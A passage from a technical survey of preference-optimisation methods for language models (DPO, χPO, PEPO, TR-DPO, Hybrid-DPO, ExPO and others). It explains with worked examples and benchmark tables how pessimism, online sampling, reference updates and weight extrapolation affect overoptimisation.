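The theorem assumes that the reference model generated the compared responses, that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can express the optimal policy. The limit $V$ must also hold for every pair of responses, including unseen ones. The χPO loss is computed only on labelled pairs. If both responses in a pair become much less likely, φ is close to the logarithm and the loss is nearly DPO's, so it doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. The assumption about $V$ keeps too much of it from going to poorly covered responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that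 enforcing this assumption may be impractical, because it would mean checking all pairs of responses for each policy. A version with an explicit reward model avoids the problem.

### Four responses and ten comparisons

An example from the same paper shows how the two penalties differ. The table uses β = 0.1 and a dataset of ten comparisons.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
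|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The learner considers only two possible rewards, the true one and one with B and C swapped. About 12% of the time, neither B nor C appears in any of the ten comparisons, so the data fit both rewards equally well. The table shows what happens if the learner picks the wrong one.

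The reference earns an average true reward of 0.30, DPO earns 0.03 and χPO earns 0.36. DPO also makes A and D, the two responses that could appear in the data, less likely. χPO raises the probability of A, a decent response with good coverage.

DPO scores 0.34 at β = 0.55, and a larger β would fix this if there were only this prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which A is only slightly better than the rest. A β large enough to protect the policy on the first prompt is too large for it to learn much on the second. With at least a constant probability, DPO's shortfall then shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ whatever β is, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while χPO's can shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but $n^{10}$ comparisons instead of $n$ at the $1/\log n$ rate.

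### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO with Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the Reddit summarisation task. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
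| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far less sensitive to a small β or long training, but its best result was not significantly better than DPO's. It also declined after four passes at β = 0.05. The extra penalty seems to have prevented damage without making the best model better.

Huang and colleagues' implementation departs from their theory. The ratios for whole responses can be enormous, which made training unstable, so they tried raising the ratio to the power ¼ in the linear term, which reduces a ratio of one billion to 178. The listed settings suggest they used this weaker penalty in five of the six rows. They also chose this power and the weight on the logarithm by a small search for each β, an advantage DPO didn't have.

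The theorem probably doesn't explain the results. $C_\pi$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the smaller HyPO model on this task ended up 27 nats from the reference. That puts $C_\pi$ above 500 billion, while the dataset has about 93,000 comparisons. The kinds of policies that do well on this task are much too far from the reference for the bound to be useful.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

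A simpler way to limit extrapolation is to add a supervised term for the chosen responses, as in the refusal experiment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from pessimism. They start with a contest in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary then picks a reward. The adversary tries to make the policy score badly compared with a baseline, but is penalised for choosing a reward that fits the comparisons poorly. A policy that relies on unseen responses does badly because the adversary can give those responses low rewards without penalty.

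Solving the contest directly is impractical for a language model. Under some conditions, however, the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so the adversary can choose the reward first. The learner's best reply is then $\pi^*$ for that reward, and the problem reduces to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on responses from the baseline, which can be the chosen responses. Fisch and colleagues also derive a loss of this form from a pessimistic objective.

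Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability the unseen third response gets, so an even split between the first and third responses minimises it. Adding the supervised term puts all the probability on the first response. It would do the same if the third response were worth 2, even though the third would then be the best.

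They also argue that changing β can't replace this term. In the DPO loss, β only changes the size of each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction. In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, the chosen responses' probability fell less with the combined loss than with DPO, and the combined loss beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Huang and colleagues object to the step that swaps the order of the choices. The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the set is also in it. The set of rewards that a fixed network architecture can represent isn't generally convex. Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt version of the example above to prove that, without convexity, the combined loss can fail in the same way as DPO.

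The table for the first prompt helps to show why. If the learner moves first, it can hedge by favouring A, which is worth 0.5 under either reward. If the adversary moves first, it must choose one reward, and the learner then favours whichever of B and C is worth more under it. Nothing in the data or the supervised term distinguishes the two rewards, so the learner may well end up with C. Adding the average of the two rewards to the set fixes this. A, B and C are all worth 0.5 under the average, and the adversary prefers it because it leaves the learner least to gain. The resulting policy scores about 0.50 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.36 for χPO.

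The counterexample depends on a set of only two rewards. A large network can probably represent something close to their average, and if so, the combined loss may work much better than in the worst case. Huang and colleagues do establish, however, that the guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general.

### When the reference is the wrong measure of coverage

χPO judges coverage by the reference's probabilities. That makes sense if the reference wrote the compared responses, but developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities for those answers aren't available.

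Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose using disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then combines them by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response:

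$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

The term $\zeta_\ell$ corrects for the fact that comparisons determine each policy's implicit rewards only up to a constant.

Leaving that correction aside, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 5% and 35%. Taking the lower probability for each response gives 60%, 5% and 10%, which become 80%, 7% and 13% after rescaling. The response on which the policies agree rises from 60% to 80%, while the other two fall from a combined 40% to 20%.

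Barla and colleagues' clearest test has one prompt and three responses, with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response makes up 93% of the responses in the data, but the reference model almost never produces it.

| Response | Average reward | Share of the data | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4% | 0.025% |
| Second (best) | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% |
| Third | 1 | 3% | 99.95% |

In this test, χPO failed to find the best response, while PEPO found it once it had enough data. χPO treats the second response's high estimated reward as unreliable because the reference rarely gives that response, although it is by far the best-measured of the three. With Barla and colleagues' β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.5 allows χPO to make a response at most about 500 times more likely. Even with exact average rewards, χPO's optimal policy would give the best response only about 12% of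 the time, for an average reward of 1.06 out of a possible 1.5.

DPO failed for a different reason. With such a small β, it puts almost all its probability on the response with the highest estimated reward, and the estimates for the two rare responses are noisy. PEPO's separate policies differ in the probabilities they assign to those two responses, so taking the minimum lowers them. The policies assign similar probabilities to the second response because every subset contains many comparisons that involve it.

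This is a clear case of too little extrapolation doing harm, but only if extrapolation means distance from the reference, because the best response is common in the data. The very small β also matters. PEPO keeps the ordinary KL penalty, which at β = 0.1 would by itself hold the best response below 4%. With exact rewards, χPO could reach 90% if β were about 0.00014. When Barla and colleagues made the reference match the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO, though the reference gave the best response 93% of the time even before training.

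### PEPO on language models

PEPO's theorem gives a single-policy guarantee that doesn't require knowing who wrote the data, but it covers only finite tables of prompts and responses in which nothing learned about one response carries over to another. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With 10^235 possible responses to a single prompt, it would also require an ensemble of about 3,800 policies, while the experiments used two to four.

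Barla and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion on UltraFeedback. Each policy in the ensemble was a small adapter on a shared frozen model, which kept memory use low. They took the minimum separately for each token to avoid slow sampling. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then fell over several passes through the data, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. The table compares methods at their best checkpoints, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge.

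| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the reference and the data. That is plausible, but ensembles often improve predictions even without pessimism. One variant of PEPO averages the policies' probabilities and subtracts η times their standard deviation. The theoretical value of η for three policies is 1.4, but 0.1 worked better, which makes the method close to a plain average. The results also come from a single random seed.

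An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. In the earlier three-response example with shared features and a bad C, every subset would contain only comparisons of A with B. Every policy would learn the same direction and move towards C, so taking the minimum would hardly help.

PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Each token requires a pass through every policy. Training produces a rule for combining policies instead of a single set of weights, so developers can't easily continue training from it. Sampling exactly from the combined policy was much slower than using the token-by-token version. The policies agreed less as training went on, and one evaluation took about 80 hours instead of 1.25.

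### Reweighting the pairs

Nguyen and colleagues change the weight of each preference pair rather than the penalty. When the policy is close to the reference, the DPO loss is roughly the sum of a term that widens the margin and one that penalises its square. The squared term's gradient points in the same direction as a KL penalty's if the responses come from the current policy. With offline data, this is true only near the start of training. In a four-response example, they found that the two gradients could point in opposite directions at small β.

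Their remedy is importance sampling, which reweights old samples to stand in for new ones. Each pair's loss gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

up to a fixed cap, which stops a few pairs from dominating. If the chosen response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 12, the weight is $e^{-17}$, or about 0.00000004, and the pair has practically no further effect. CHES filtering removes troublesome pairs before training, whereas this method silences them as the policy moves away.

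The method assumes that the reference generated the responses and that the policy and the reference can produce the same ones. If the policy starts giving responses that the reference never gives, no weighting of the old data can represent them. Nguyen and colleagues consider this helpful, because training then stops instead of extrapolating further. However, the method also can't be used to judge whether the new responses are good.

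They tested it in 2025 on Llama-3.2-3B. On Reddit summaries at β = 0.01, their method and χPO avoided the decline seen in the other methods. The importance-sampled policy stopped about 30 nats from the reference, so its limit still allowed a lot of movement. At a more usual β of 0.05 and with one pass through the data, the results were mixed. The models in the first column below were trained on Anthropic's HH data, and those in the other two on UltraFeedback.

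| Method | HH win rate (GPT-4 judge) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-sampled DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO and the supervised term both did worse than plain DPO on HH by about four points, which is well outside the variation between seeds. When β is already large enough to prevent a collapse, a further restriction can cost more than it gains. The AlpacaEval differences are too small to mean much.

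### Pessimism when choosing among samples

The same trade-off arises without training in best-of-N sampling, where a larger N reaches rarer responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well any such method can do with an imperfect reward model.

They prove that coverage sets a limit that extra computing can't overcome. For any method, there is a case in which it falls short of a policy with coverage $C$ by at least

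$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

where ε is again the reward model's mean squared error on reference samples. If $C$ is 100 and the typical error is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. The result concerns the worst case, and a reward model whose errors happen to be harmless could do better.

Best-of-N can match this limit if N is well chosen and no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference. If N is too large, best-of-N can often return a bad response that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response that the reference produces once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time and best-of-100,000 almost always.

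Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws samples from the reference but accepts or rejects them so that the output approximately follows a χ²-penalised policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that policy would return the bad response at most about 0.1% of the time, however many samples it drew. On GSM8K, with several reference models, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's did not fall. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a fixed β, and that a suitable β achieves the best possible guarantee.

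The cap also applies when the rare response is correct. Best-of-100,000 would then return the right answer almost every time, but the pessimistic method at β = 0.1 would return it only about once in 1,000 attempts.

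## Collecting new samples and moving the reference

Pessimism keeps a policy close to the responses its existing data covers. Another approach is to let the policy move a short way, collect data on the responses it now gives, and repeat. This can involve sampling new responses from the current model, labelling them, and replacing the reference with the current model. The online DPO loop that Kim and colleagues analyse does all three in every round, but the steps have different effects.

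### What each change does

In the report's first example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and the reference gives C a probability of 1%. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C 25%. If that policy becomes the new reference, optimising again at β = 1 multiplies each probability by $e^r$ a second time and renormalises. C rises to 90%, as it would in a single round at β = 0.5. If the reward stays the same and each round's optimal policy becomes the next reference, $T$ rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/T. In this example, the two rounds move the policy 0.68 and 0.95 nats from their respective references, but the final policy is 3.8 nats from the original reference.

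New samples change which responses labellers see. A pair of responses from the original reference includes C about 2% of the time, compared with 43% for a pair from the first-round policy. If C's high estimated reward is wrong and its true reward is −4, labellers can discover this before a second round makes C dominant. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B will keep giving C the same high score.

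New samples without labels provide much less information. Song and colleagues' HyPO uses them only to estimate KL. Pan and colleagues tested keeping the chosen responses fixed and always using the current policy's samples as the rejected ones, whether or not they were worse. When the implicit rewards are small, every pair gets about the same gradient weight. The gradient of the policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so lowering the probability of those samples has almost no net effect. The training is then roughly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty.

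Their results with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model fit this. After training on UltraFeedback, the model had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 37.6% with this online method and 35.8% with fine-tuning alone. On the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

### Online and offline training at the same KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed the samples and their labels but kept the reference fixed and used the IPO loss throughout. Their offline runs trained on a fixed dataset, while their online runs sampled pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a proxy preference model trained on the same dataset. The online runs therefore used no additional human judgements.

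The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judgement. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak, even though Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline runs extensively. Its advantage at the peak was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

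They then tested five possible explanations. The first was that online training covers more responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on them. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the order was random, the pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on chatbot conversations, where they came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

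The second explanation was that the offline responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which was very good, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. This may be because the pairs show which of two good responses is better, but not that either is better than the starting model's responses.

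The third explanation was that offline policies judge pairs less accurately than a separate preference model. They do, but better judgement did not produce better responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly under half correctly and wrote better responses. The last two explanations were the contrastive loss and the size of the policies, but switching to a non-contrastive loss or to larger policies did not remove the gap either. Using responses close to those of the starting policy did help offline training.

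These results agree with the bandit and length experiments, in which new samples helped most when the reward peak was far away. They also suggest that a comparison is most useful while the policy still gives responses like the ones compared.

### How much comes from the preference model

Online training in these experiments also adds a separate preference model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that this model explains part of the gap. They test whether offline training can gain some of the same benefit without new samples.

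Their method, DP3O, first trains an explicit preference model on the original comparisons. It then trains the policy on the same pairs, but replaces each label with a probability. If the preference model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of winning, the policy's target is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With α = 0, β = 0.1 and $\hat p$ = 75%, the loss on a pair is lowest when the log ratio has shifted by 11 nats, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling beyond that.

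Zhang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH data with Pythia-2.8B and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table averages each policy's win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses. The last two columns give the results after they randomly reversed some of the labels.

| Method | Training time | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
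| DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | – | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | – | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 2.67 hours in total | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO. It used no new responses, human labels or reference, so on-policy sampling can't explain that half of the gap. Softer labels alone don't explain it either, because two methods that soften every label by a constant did worse than DPO. Using DPO's implicit reward to set the probabilities also worked worse than using the explicit model.

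The remaining half is consistent with a real benefit from new samples. DP3O's gains were smaller on larger models. With Llama 3 8B, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for DPO, but its raw win rate was slightly lower than DPO's.

### How strongly to hold on to the reference

It makes sense to check whether a smaller β would be enough before replacing the reference. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the models' length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores and how often the Mistral policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

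| β | Mistral 7B score | Tulu 2 7B score | Pairs Mistral ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | unusable output | 70.4% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models. But halving the best β did serious damage. The Mistral policy ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, but its responses were worse there than at any other value tested.

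A small β also changed the probabilities of a few tokens by extreme amounts. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and responses got longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent this.

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the loss. They prove that this replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which amounts to using a reference that gives every response the same probability. Without the reference, Mistral scored highest at β = 100, with 12.84, and its responses were twice as long as those of the best DPO model. At that β, the loss on a pair is close to zero once the chosen response is only 0.05 nats more likely than the rejected one, so training mostly corrects the order of pairs and then stops. The experiment doesn't test reference-free methods that add length normalisation or a supervised term.

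They then tried stronger models as references. Mistral 7B reached 20.25 with a later Mistral model as its reference, but only 15.37 with Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model. Llama 3 was the better reference for Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. A stronger reference seems to help only if it resembles the model being trained. Mistral 7B's best result was still slightly below the later Mistral model's score of 20.55, so much of the gain may have come from imitating that model.

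### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, isolate the third change. Their method, TR-DPO, keeps the original pairs and labels and moves only the reference. The soft version mixes the two sets of weights after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

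The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps.

In the ideal case, moving the reference has the same optimum as using a smaller β, so any advantage must come from how training reaches that optimum. The DPO loss flattens as the margin on a pair grows. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen responses once it has started. Moving the reference resets the margin to zero, where the loss is steeper and more curved.

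At α = 0.6, one of the paper's main settings, the reference trails the policy by less than one training step on average. The margins therefore stay near zero, and every pair keeps updating the policy however far it has moved from the original model. In practice, only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

They first repeated the small tree experiment in which DPO moved probability onto unseen paths. On average over 100 runs, both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those paths and raised that of the chosen one. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH data at several values of β and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At higher KL, DPO's scores declined earlier, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak further from the original model.

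The benefits depended heavily on the settings. In direct comparisons on Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B with α = 0.6 beat DPO 46.6% of the time and lost 41.2%. With α = 0.8, it won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. At 12 billion parameters, both versions narrowly lost to DPO on summaries. With Llama 3 8B, however, α = 0.8 raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 18.2% to 27.3%. The gain was smaller, from 40.3% to 43.5%, when training started from the official chat model.

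### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Another option is to ignore the reference only on pairs where it favours the rejected response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues showed that DPO often leaves such pairs in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the cause "premature satisfaction", meaning that DPO's training signal weakens once the policy favours the rejected response less than the reference does, even if the policy still favours it.

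Let $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy and the reference. Their method changes one term in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

This method is called Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of that name. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats and the trained policy favours it by only 1 nat, then at β = 0.1 DPO's gradient weight on the pair is 0.13 and Hybrid-DPO's is 0.52. At β = 0.01, the weights are 0.45 and 0.50, so lowering β removes most of the difference.

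Better references don't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a well-aligned Llama 3 8B reference ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs wrongly. In a comparison that changed only the loss, Hybrid-DPO raised the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its responses beat DPO's 55.9% of the time.

They report a much larger average relative improvement over DPO, 41.2%, but that version also uses a stronger reference and requires an extra margin of 10 nats. In the ablation with Llama 3 8B, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing the two additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points. The change to the loss therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain.

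Hybrid-DPO treats the label as correct whenever it conflicts with the reference, which can amplify errors when labels are noisy. If labellers split evenly on the 20-nat pair, DPO would leave the reference's preference unchanged, since the labels contain no evidence against it. Hybrid-DPO at β = 0.1 would halve that preference to 10 nats, because it ignores the reference only for the half of the labels that conflict with it.

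### Which responses to collect

Pan and colleagues examine which responses are worth collecting. They prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference, the optimal policy is the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the policy can get.

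The formula doesn't imply such a limit at the smaller values of β that developers normally use. If 60% of the chosen responses, 40% of the rejected ones and half of the reference model's responses are good, then the optimal model's responses are good 69% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

Still, the quality of the chosen responses had the larger effect in their experiments. They sorted five UltraFeedback responses per prompt by reward. When the worst response was the rejected one, training raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8 with the second-worst response as the chosen one, and to 36.5 with the best. When the best response was always chosen, using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the score only to 33.6. In another comparison with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap added about one point.

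Pan and colleagues' policy improved a great deal even when both responses in a pair came from the top of the quality range. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs of very good responses barely helped. The two experiments used different losses, models and sources of responses, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

A small share of the model's own responses also helped, mainly when the other data were good. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

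### When repeated rounds settle, oscillate or concentrate

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can express the reward, the pairs that developers sample don't affect the DPO optimum. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens without the Bradley-Terry assumption, mostly for IPO. If μ is the distribution of sampled responses, the IPO optimum is

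$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\text{ beats }y')\Big)$$

Each response's score is its average win rate against the samples, so it depends on which responses are sampled. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. If 80% of the samples are Z and the rest are split evenly between X and Y, Y's average win rate is 85.5% and X's is 54.5%. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the policy then makes Y about 22 times as likely as X, although X beats every other response. If 80% of the samples are X instead, X scores slightly higher than Y.

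Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution ranks such an overall winner first for every set of preferences that has one, but that for each such set, some distribution does. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks responses correctly however they are sampled. Sampling more of the better responses can then widen the gaps between them.

Over repeated rounds, the policy influences both its next samples and its next reference. Chen and colleagues describe this with two numbers, λ and $a$. The first is the share of samples that comes from the current policy, $\pi_t$. The second determines the next reference, which is proportional to $\pi_t^{a}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-a}$. Setting $a=0$ keeps the original reference, and $a=1$ replaces it with the current policy.

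If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 75% of the time, and all samples come from the current policy. With a fixed, uniform reference, the policy oscillates if β is below about 0.14 and is certain to settle if β is above about 0.22. With $a=0.9$, it oscillates if β is below about 0.33, and with a fully replaced reference it oscillates at every β. Drawing half of the samples from a fixed uniform source halves the 0.14 and 0.33 thresholds.

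If the preferences have a clear and consistent order, the policy may lose its variety. With full replacement of the reference, all the probability eventually goes to the top response. With partial replacement, a fixed difference in win rate eventually shifts the log-odds between two responses by $1/(1-a)$ times as much as it does in one round. At β = 0.1, a 10-point advantage makes a response 2.7 times as likely as its rival after one round from a uniform reference, but about 22,000 times as likely in the long run if $a=0.9$ and the advantage stays the same.

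Concentration on the best response isn't necessarily bad, but it reduces how much the model can learn from further rounds. Once one response has 99% of the probability, two samples will be identical at least 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues checked these predictions by applying the formulas to 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered sets of preferences over four responses. Lowering β, using more on-policy samples and replacing more of the reference generally increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the consistent ones. They built the preferences from human ratings, but compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which can itself create cycles. They didn't train language models, so the simulations don't show how common these failures are in practice.

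### Labels, compute and accumulated errors

Online training needs many labels. One of Tang and colleagues' runs takes 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, or 128,000 labelled pairs, which is more than the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the Reddit summary dataset. A new run would need new labels. Developers therefore usually have a preference model label the pairs.

Generating and scoring responses also takes computing time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of iterative DPO took almost three times as long as one DPO run. TR-DPO avoids this extra time because it needs no new responses. However, developers can no longer compute the reference's probabilities once and reuse them throughout training.

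A preference model's mistakes can build up over the rounds. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the proxy preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses the proxy was trained on. Iterative DPO adds to the problem because it uses the preference model to pick the best and worst of several samples, which favours responses that the model scores far too high or too low.

Zhang and colleagues' results with reversed labels show how much the quality of the preference model matters. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO still improved in every round and overtook ordinary DPO in the third. With 45% reversed, it got worse in every round, and by the end its responses beat the starting model's only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO. Retraining the preference model on fresh human comparisons of the latest responses could catch such errors between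 rounds, but developers would have to pay for human labels again.

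## Extrapolating the weights after training

The methods so far move a policy by training it. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues move it further without more training. Their method, ExPO (April 2024), sets the weights to $\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after preference training. At α = 0.5, this extends the change from preference training by half. ExPO requires choosing α, but no new comparisons or gradients.

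The argument for ExPO starts from how little preference training changes the weights. In one 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, DPO moved the weights about 1/28 as far as the supervised fine-tuning before it. Over such a short distance, quality should be roughly linear in the weights, so if the step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ improved the model, a slightly longer step should improve it more. Models partway between the two did get steadily better towards $\theta_1$, but this doesn't test whether models beyond $\theta_1$ are better still.

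### Partly trained and finished models

Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Zephyr model with DPO on UltraFeedback for 10%, 20% and 40% of the usual 478 steps, and compared the results with the released model, which was trained for all 478. For each model, they tried several values of α on 1,000 held-out prompts and kept the one with the highest average score from a separate reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

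| Share of training steps | Best α | Before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With ExPO, the 20% run beat the fully trained model by 4 points. It took about 3 GPU-hours, including the search for α, compared with 12 for full training. When α was too large, quality dropped sharply and responses became abnormally long. Some models wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

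ExPO also improved twelve released models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by up to 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.37 on MT-Bench. The best α for each model was between 0.1 and 0.5. For seven of them it was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger α may work better for those models.

### The same step on log-probabilities

The step has a clear meaning if one takes it on log-probabilities instead of weights. The new policy is then

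$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $\pi_1$ solves the KL-regularised objective, the ratio in brackets is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(1+\alpha)r/\beta}$$

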